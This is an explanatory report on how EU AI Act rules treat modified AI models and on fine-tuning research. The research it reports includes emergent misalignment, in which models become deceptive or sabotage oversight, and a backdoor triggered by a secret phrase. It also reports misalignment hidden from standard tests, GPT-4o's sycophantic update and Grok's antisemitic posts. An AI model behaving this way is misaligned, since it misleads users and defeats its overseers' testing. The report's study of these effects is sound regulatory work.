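The duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of evaluations and protections. According to the guidelines, this is because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the Commission expects the original developer to anticipate smaller modifications in its risk assessment.

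The consultation draft had another rule for cases where the original training and the modification together passed 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. Hacker and Holweg approved of it because it stopped firms from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development between them. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines omits this rule. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the second firm has used less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the indicative criterion. The guidelines also don't explain whether several rounds of fine-tuning count together.

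The tests for systems and models can produce different results for the same update. The Commission regards a new version of a developer's own model as the same model. But if the vendor of the job-screening tool switches to that version, the switch may be a substantial modification that requires a new conformity assessment. The vendor would have to test its tool to find out, because the developer has no new model to declare.

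### The Code of Practice and the developer's own updates

Since a developer's later versions remain the same model, the main check on them is the duty to assess systemic risk continuously. Under the guidelines, developers can combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Most large developers have chosen to show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and was published in July 2025. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the signatories.

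Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. Possible causes include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a new way of using the model, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests were unreliable. If the signatory makes the change itself, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before it releases the changed version.

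A signatory also updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if a model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

A model that is at least as safe as one already assessed faces fewer requirements. The developer must have no reason to expect a materially different kind of systemic risk, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks of the relevant abilities, and there must be no other known difference that would foreseeably increase the risk. The developer then doesn't need an independent outside evaluation for that risk. If the model meets this standard for every systemic risk, the developer doesn't need to provide the six-monthly updates either.

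This is closer to the load line rule than the compute threshold is, because the developer has to reconsider the model when the reasons for accepting it no longer hold, however small the change. It also covers tools and other changes outside the weights. But the developer has no formula like the one for freeboard, and judges for itself whether its justification is still valid. An outdated Model Report also doesn't by itself stop anyone from using the model.

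Developers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. The Commission warns that they may face more requests for information, including about modifications made throughout the model's life.

### Criticism of the compute test

The guidelines use the amount of computing as a practical indicator of the effects that matter, which are changes in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Critics object mainly that the amount of computing doesn't always reflect these effects. Endal and colleagues, a group of compliance professionals, point out that some changes need little compute but still alter a model's risks considerably. They add that modifiers may struggle to estimate the original compute without the developer's help.

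Hacker and Holweg, a law professor and a professor of operations management, make the objection more fully. They were responding to the consultation draft, but the final guidelines kept the one-third figure. They note that even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. The experiments in the next section support this. Prompts, filters and document retrieval need no training, so a threshold for training compute doesn't cover them.

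In one example, an organisation fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech from an internet forum. If the fine-tuning takes less than a third of the original compute, the organisation does not count as a provider. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning, and the resulting abusive chatbot is not a high-risk system, so nobody would have to evaluate it or reduce its risks.

The Commission defends training compute as a criterion that is reasonably easy to estimate and that many small firms can check for themselves. In its published answers to common questions, it says the high threshold lets "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without an excessive burden. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may reach the threshold at present, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because firms may use more compute for modifications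 in future.

The Commission could also reply that one third is only indicative, and that it can still treat a modifier as a provider if a smaller change has a significant effect. That would cover the hate-speech bot. But in its answers to common questions, the Commission says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small firm that read this would reasonably conclude that it was safe below that line, and the Commission would struggle to fine it for a change that its own explanation appeared to exempt.

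### Adding a scan for consequences

Hacker and Holweg considered two simpler alternatives before proposing their own. One was to treat every modification as substantial until tests show otherwise, which would fit the Act's concern with risk, but many firms couldn't afford the testing. The other was to treat small modifications as insubstantial by default. That rule is cheap and clear, but even a small dataset can change a model substantially.

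Their "compute and consequence scanning" test keeps the one-third threshold and adds a short risk analysis for modifications below it. The analysis is adapted from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank the ways a product could fail by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice. A modifier would become a provider if it passed the compute threshold or if the scan found a major risk. An increase in general risks such as discrimination would trigger the ordinary documentation duties, while the heavier safety duties would apply only if the change affected systemic risk.

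They apply the test to several cases:

- **Document retrieval.** A model that looks up files in an ordinary company archive raises no significant new risk. One that retrieves documents from a nuclear oversight agency probably does.
- **Fine-tuning.** Well-curated industrial data is usually harmless. News reports that name people accused of crimes could lead the model to make false accusations, so fine-tuning on them is substantial even if it takes very little compute.
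- **System prompts.** Most changes are insubstantial, but an instruction to produce hate speech or deceptive answers is not.

Hacker and Holweg don't make the model's provider responsible for every danger. In another example, a factory's maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated manual and a worker gets hurt. Tests of the model would probably miss the error, because they would compare its answers with the same outdated manual. Hacker and Holweg think liability law gives the firm a better incentive to choose the right documents. In retrieval cases, they would apply provider status only to potentially catastrophic uses.

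The hybrid test would catch the hate-speech bot and other modifications whose danger is apparent from the data or the instructions. It would be less effective against emergent misalignment, the problem that Hacker and Holweg use to argue against relying on compute alone. A scan depends on someone foreseeing the harm, and emergent misalignment is by definition unexpected. A firm could examine its training data honestly, find nothing alarming and still release a model that behaves much worse. It would have to test the model after training, at least briefly, and compare it with the original to detect this. The firm also has a reason to look less carefully, because it carries out the scan itself and must take on new duties if it finds a major risk.

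It is also unclear how the test would treat a modification that reduces some risks and increases another. Hacker and Holweg class a modification as substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, but also as insubstantial if it reduces several kinds of risk and worsens only one, provided that the reduced risks are the most relevant to the system's purpose. A medical model might become more accurate and less biased but also more willing to explain how to make a toxin. Judged by the model's medical purpose, the change would be insubstantial, but judged by the severity of the possible harm, it would be substantial. For a safety certificate, the severe risk would have to be decisive, because better diagnosis doesn't make the toxin less dangerous.

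### The position in December 2026

The rules on high-risk systems, including the duty to reassess them after a substantial modification, do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It postponed the rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

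Systems already on the market before those dates are also exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A modification can therefore bring an old system under the Act for the first time. Like *El Faro*'s owner, providers of older AI systems will have an incentive to describe their redesigns as routine, or to avoid improving the systems.

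The rules on general-purpose models are further along. Providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the Act began a year later. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself and require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues found it unclear what this means for a firm that substantially modifies one of these models in the meantime, since the firm may have duties before the original developer does.

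The Commission has also promised guidelines on substantial modification of high-risk systems. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidance it published in May 2026 covers only which systems count as high-risk. In June, CERRE still described the modification guidelines as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them since. Providers preparing for December 2027 therefore have the Act's definition and the Blue Guide to work from, but no official answer for cases such as the retrained job-screening tool.

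## Small changes with large effects: fine-tuning experiments and two product updates

The EU's one-third rule uses the amount of computing in a modification to judge how much it matters. Since 2023, researchers have in effect tested that idea by fine-tuning models on small datasets and comparing their behaviour before and after. The results range from models that misbehave in ways their training data never showed to models that become slightly safer. Two updates to commercial chatbots in 2025 raise the same question, though the developer said the fault in the second lay outside the model.

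### Weaker refusals after harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied two models trained to refuse dangerous requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the models' developers prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

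To sabotage GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on ten openly harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. They then repeated the test with harmless data, using public collections of ordinary instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. They trained for one pass through each collection.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
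|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (text) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (text) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training. They suggested that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against a model's tendency to refuse. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down to 21.8%. Mixing in 1,000 gave about the same rate, still four times the original.

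The training settings also mattered. Larger update steps and smaller batches of examples generally made Llama less safe, so two firms could fine-tune the same model on the same harmless data and end up with different levels of risk.

### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. This goes beyond refusing less often, because the users had not asked for harmful advice.

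*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in that study. One used the same requests with secure code. The other used the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither produced broad misbehaviour on the original tests, so the flawed code alone did not seem to explain the result. Betley's team suspected that the model had picked up the malicious intent that undisclosed flaws imply.

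The study is best known for finding that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure comes from eight questions that the study's researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

In January 2026, *Nature* published a longer version, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In Science Media Centre New Zealand's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute says the method is sound and the new version adds important checks, including other kinds of harmful training data. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says the effect appeared in up to half of the cases analysed in models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder.

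OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions from Betley's study and used a stricter grader. Wrong answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes it harder for an assessor to judge a modification by reading its training data.

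The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so a loss of refusals can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside the models, called features, that correspond to toxic or sarcastic characters. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

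### The compute in a damaging fine-tune

One of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested was Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 5,400 code examples. If those examples averaged about 550 tokens, the total was 3 million tokens, and the usual estimate for full fine-tuning gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's fallback threshold for models with systemic risk, is more than two million times as much. A firm would have to fine-tune this model on nearly 8 trillion tokens to reach it. Even the fallback for other general-purpose models is about 26,000 times the compute in the example. (Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA, which would have taken about a third less.)

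Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. For every model Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, they trained a copy on secure code with the same settings, so the two runs used roughly the same compute and changed the same number of weights. In one of two pairs of runs, the insecure version of Llama-3.1-70B was significantly less aligned than the secure one. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the harmful run would also have covered the harmless one.

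### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about how it would react to a betrayal, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as affected only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

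GPT-4o showed the effect again, most strongly in tests of deception. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse than its control, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points worse. Three others, including Llama-3.1-70B, showed it in one run. The two runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the order of the examples. A firm could therefore test one fine-tuned copy, find no effect, retrain with the same data and settings, and release a worse model.

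Other data can have a stronger effect than insecure code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of about 17% to 35% across its models and subjects, while models fine-tuned on good data rarely gave misaligned answers.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), the broadest comparison so far, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on good answers, and these barely changed. Among the models trained on bad answers, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the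 worst possible behaviour.

Ministral, the least resistant model, also lost nearly seven percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B appeared the most resistant, but it has an unusual architecture, and LoRA left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers unchanged. Its result may therefore reflect the training method more than the model's resistance. Gemma-4-31B, the next most resistant model and also one of the newest, shifted by 0.079, mostly because of a large rise in deception.

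Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The results are compatible because the largest model in the second study had 70 billion parameters, and the consistent effects in the first appeared only above 200 billion. The second study also used many kinds of data besides code. A regulator could not safely exempt small models on this evidence.

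A common test can also miss the change. After training on insecure code, the eight models on average gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but they showed more discrimination on the fuller test. Similarly, a model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

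Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much research of this kind needs stronger evidence before anyone uses it to decide on deployment or regulation. They object to vague concepts, fragile datasets and weak experimental designs. The matched controls in the newer studies address part of this criticism by separating the effect of bad answers from the effect of fine-tuning. Measurement is still a weakness because nearly all these studies use AI models as judges. Domingues and colleagues checked their judges against only one human annotator and trained each combination of model and data once.

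### Predicting which answers will change

Once developers have the data for a fine-tune, they can partly predict which answers will get worse. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its internal activity. They then recorded its activity on each of 822 test prompts and measured how far that activity was from the average. Finally, they fine-tuned the model and scored its answers.

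The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more malicious the answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. This probably overstates how well the method predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the best-performing layer of the model. The method also ranks prompts but doesn't estimate how misaligned the model will be overall. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

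An assessor could use this distance to choose test questions, concentrating on those closest to the new data. Judging a dataset by its subject alone would be less useful. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

### Reversing the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein found that many models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than the secure control. In five of the seven affected runs, that copy had learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. Stopping early is easy, but a developer has to test the saved copies to know when to stop.

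Further training can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a misaligned GPT-4o and fine-tuned it on secure code, and the misalignment almost disappeared within 200 examples. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it came from a different field.

Later experiments make this look less dependable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. At first the model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples and then to resist further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. They call the effect brittle. Both the damage and the repair can depend on superficial features of the data, which makes it hard to certify a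 standard repair.

A repair may also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, it was still 22%.

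When they instead trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and 10,000 harmless examples afterwards, the rate with the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, so a large amount of good data removed most of the problem. One of the original study's controls, training on insecure code for teaching, also turned out to produce some misaligned answers. When the question mentioned preparing a class, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o models.

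Someone could create such a gap on purpose. In 2023 Qi and colleagues built a model that scored 4.2% on their harmfulness test, close to the original's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the prompt included a secret phrase. Both this model and the diluted versions of GPT-4o would have passed standard tests. These experiments also show how much behaviour can vary with the same weights, since the only difference between the 0.4% and 25% results was a short formatting instruction.

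### Fine-tuning that does little harm, or helps

Much ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model about as safe as it was. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics and science questions. They varied the LoRA settings and tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally worsened in the first two passes and then improved. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer, and only the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe.

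Qi and colleagues tested after a single pass. In this newer study, safety was generally still getting worse at that stage. That may explain part of the difference, although the models and data also differed.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found another reason for caution about alarming results. Some models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions replied to unsafe prompts with a single letter. The automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A second judge, which measured whether the model complied with the request, sometimes led to different conclusions. An assessor would need to read some of the answers before deciding that a modification had used up a safety margin.

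Two other studies of harmless fine-tuning found similar variation. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that safety changed in no consistent direction across several training methods and model families. Llama models were the most robust, while Gemma became less safe in all 11 hazard categories. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that safety scores shifted, often substantially, with the random seed and with how randomly the model chose its words.

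Small changes to the weights can also make a model safer. *SafeGene* (2026) fine-tuned models from five families for particular tasks, and the average success rate of attacks rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. Adding a small reusable set of weights designed to restore safety cut the rate to 28.4%, below where it had started, and accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) reports that its medical model behaved unsafely about 3–5% less than its base model under attack. A difference that small could be due to chance, given how much scores vary between seeds.

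If every fine-tune ended a certificate, developers would need a new assessment even after a repair like SafeGene's. The load line rule exempts beneficial alterations, but an AI developer has to run the tests to find out whether a change is beneficial.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

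Before release, the update's results on automatic tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. It presumably also passed OpenAI's safety tests, which mostly assess harm by malicious users, since those can block a release.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company relied on the metrics and users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

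OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the new rewards weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but that was not enough without a test for sycophancy.

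OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. Even if a rule had required developers to report material changes, OpenAI might well not have reported this one, since it did not think the change was material. It did not disclose how far the weights had moved or how much compute the update took, so the case can't show how behaviour relates to the measured size of a change.

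By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI edited the system prompt. It says this reduced much of the harm while the new weights were still in use. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the other results are good.

A certificate stating only that GPT-4o resisted malicious users might have stayed valid throughout, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update weakened that resistance. The people at risk were ordinary users, some of whom were asking for deeply personal advice.

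### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that the trouble began with an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update changed code that runs before a request reaches the model. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* reports that the faulty code was active for 16 hours and quotes xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

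According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the code had put an outdated instruction into the system prompt. The instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI paused the replies, removed the code and published the new system prompt.

On this account, a certificate that depended only on the weights would have remained valid while the product published Nazi references, but nobody outside xAI could easily check the account. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, also asks about an update released on July 4, three days before the faulty code, and whether xAI's tests had shown any signs of antisemitism. The letter also cites an episode in May, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification"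 and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review.

Even if xAI identified the trigger correctly, the weights may have affected how Grok responded to it. Dubiński and colleagues tried a very similar instruction on GPT-4.1, telling it not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version fine-tuned on secure code gave misaligned answers. Versions fine-tuned on insecure code gave them at especially high rates, although their training had included a special prompt meant to prevent misalignment. The experiment shows that the same instruction can be harmless with one set of weights and harmful with another, though it can't show what Grok's weights were like. An assessor would therefore have to test the prompt and the weights together.

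A week later xAI described a different fault in its newer model, Grok 4, and Willison (2025) recorded it on his blog. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found a viral meme about the earlier episode and answered "MechaHitler". xAI fixed this by editing the prompts. The answer came from new material on other people's websites, so it could have appeared without any change to the weights, the prompt or xAI's code.

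## Measuring how far a modified model differs, and detecting that it was modified

If a certificate is to depend on how much a model has changed, assessors need a way to measure the change, and people who rely on the certificate need a way to detect whether the model has changed at all. Researchers have made more progress on detection. An outsider can now detect very small changes to some commercial models for less than a dollar a year, but there is still no agreed measure of how much a change matters.

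### Comparing capability profiles

In 2025 Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a framework to help European regulators decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. A regulator could compare the two versions' broad abilities or their answers to individual questions. The regulator could also estimate the change from proxies, such as the compute used to modify the model.

To compare abilities, testers give both versions questions of known difficulty and work out a level for each ability. Roughly speaking, this is the difficulty at which the model gets half the questions right. The list of levels is the model's capability profile. Let *b*ᵢ be the baseline's level in ability *i*, *m*ᵢ the modified model's level, and *n* the number of abilities. Two formulas turn the differences into a single distance:

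L1 = |*m*₁ − *b*₁| + |*m*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*m*ₙ − *b*ₙ|

L∞ = the largest of |*m*₁ − *b*₁|, |*m*₂ − *b*₂|, …, |*m*ₙ − *b*ₙ|

L1 adds up all the changes, while L∞ (L-infinity) takes only the biggest one. They can disagree, as in this invented example with four abilities on a ten-point scale:

| | Certified baseline | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Mathematics | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
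| Programming | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Chemistry | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| L1 distance from baseline | | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| L∞ distance from baseline | | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Update A would count as a new model and update B would not if the rule allowed an L1 distance of up to 1.5. The result would be reversed if the rule instead allowed an L∞ distance of up to 1.0.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 distance because it can be added across successive updates. If one update raises programming ability by 0.3 and the next raises it by 0.4, the total distance is 0.7. The distances add up this way only when the updates affect different abilities or move the same ability in the same direction.

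L1 suits the question of whether a model has become broadly different. For a safety certificate, update B is probably more worrying, since better chemistry might help somebody make a weapon. L∞ picks out update B here, but it would give the same result for a model that had improved by 1.2 in writing, or lost 1.2 in chemistry through unlearning. An equivalent of the load line rule would set an upper limit for each dangerous ability and check whether the modified model exceeds it.

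### Comparing answers one by one

Two versions can have the same profile and still answer many questions differently. To measure this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a score called CAPA, or chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised it for multiple-choice tests:

CAPA = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

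*c*obs = (1/|*D*|) × Σₓ Σₒ *p*₁(*o*) × *p*₂(*o*)

*c*exp = *p̄*₁ × *p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁) × (1 − *p̄*₂) × (1/|*D*|) × Σₓ 1/(|*O*(*x*)| − 1)

Here *D* is the set of questions and |*D*| is its size. Each question *x* has |*O*(*x*)| possible answers, and *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer *o*. The observed agreement, *c*obs, is the probability that the models would choose the same answer. The average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer are *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂. These are used to calculate *c*exp, an estimate of how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. CAPA ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

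Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. The baseline and the modified model both get 80% right, and they choose the same option on 900 questions. In the simplest version of CAPA, each model gives probability 1 to the option it picks. Then *c*exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.653, and CAPA is (0.900 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.71. An accuracy check would show no change, although a tenth of the answers differ. The medical training mentioned in the first section had this effect on a model's legal answers.

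Even identical models can score well below 1 on the full version of CAPA. Suppose a model gives 80% to the right option on every four-option question and spreads the rest evenly. Its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself, *c*obs, is 0.653, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so its CAPA is 0. An assessor should therefore compare a modified model's score with the baseline's score against itself.

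Pacchiardi and colleagues think capability profiles are better for general-purpose models, because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. They think CAPA is useful for checking a particular field. But CAPA can miss a large change in ability. A modified model might answer all the easier questions as before but start solving harder ones it used to get wrong. If those harder questions are a small part of the test, CAPA stays high while the capability level jumps. For dangerous abilities, an assessor would want both CAPA and a capability profile.

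### How ten small updates add up

Suppose a rule allows an L1 distance of up to 0.5, and a developer releases ten updates that each raise chemistry by 0.15 and programming by 0.05.

| After update | L1 distance from previous version | L1 distance from certified baseline | Chemistry level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.50 |

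Every update passes easily if the assessor compares it with the previous version, but the third fails when compared with the certified baseline, and the tenth is at four times the limit. The periodic check that CERRE suggested for small updates would catch this if the assessor still had the baseline or its test results.

In drug trials, statisticians call this problem bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with two accuracy measures and a margin of five percentage points. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but after ten approvals in a row both measures would be 6.25 points lower.

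Comparing updates only with the first version caused a different problem in their simulations. When the software improved and then declined, this policy kept approving worse and worse versions. Feng and colleagues therefore proposed testing each update against every version approved so far, while limiting the expected number of bad approvals. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that such limits hold only if the test data keep coming from the same conditions. A chatbot's users and the tricks attackers try on it change all the time.

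Comparing a modified model with the baseline is probably enough for a certificate. The certificate states that the model met a standard, and this remains true if a later version loses an improvement that the standard never required. A regulator that wants products to keep improving has more reason to adopt the stricter policy.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, so an assessor who tests only the first and last versions will miss them. If five updates each raise a model's chemistry level by 0.2 and the next five each lower it by 0.2, the assessor will find no change, even though the level was a full point higher after the fifth update.

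Averages also hide opposite changes. A research lab run by Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London retrained Qwen3.5-397B, an openly released Chinese model, to change its values. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's overall benchmark average barely moved, from 73.0 to 73.6. Its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but its score for robustness fell from 66.7 to 42.2. On adversarial safety tests, which the average leaves out, the model's score fell from 95.9 to 78.8. L1 and L∞ ignore the signs of changes, so gains in one ability don't cancel out losses in another. But if a model gets better at questions about toxins and worse at questions about plastics, and both count as one ability, a comparison of individual answers could show those changes while L1 and L∞ can't.

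### Compute, data and the size of the update

Full testing of every update would be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also list quantities that a regulator could use as proxies. These include the money and compute used in the modification, the amount and variety of the data, and the strength of the change, such as how far the weights moved. Some proxies don't suit some modifications. For example, compute and data can't be used to measure the effect of quantisation, which can alter a model without any training.

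The framework does not establish how well any proxy predicts a change in behaviour. To test this, researchers would apply one modification method, such as quantisation, at several strengths to several models and measure how much each capability profile changes. A regulator would then use the proxy only if it predicted the size of those changes well.

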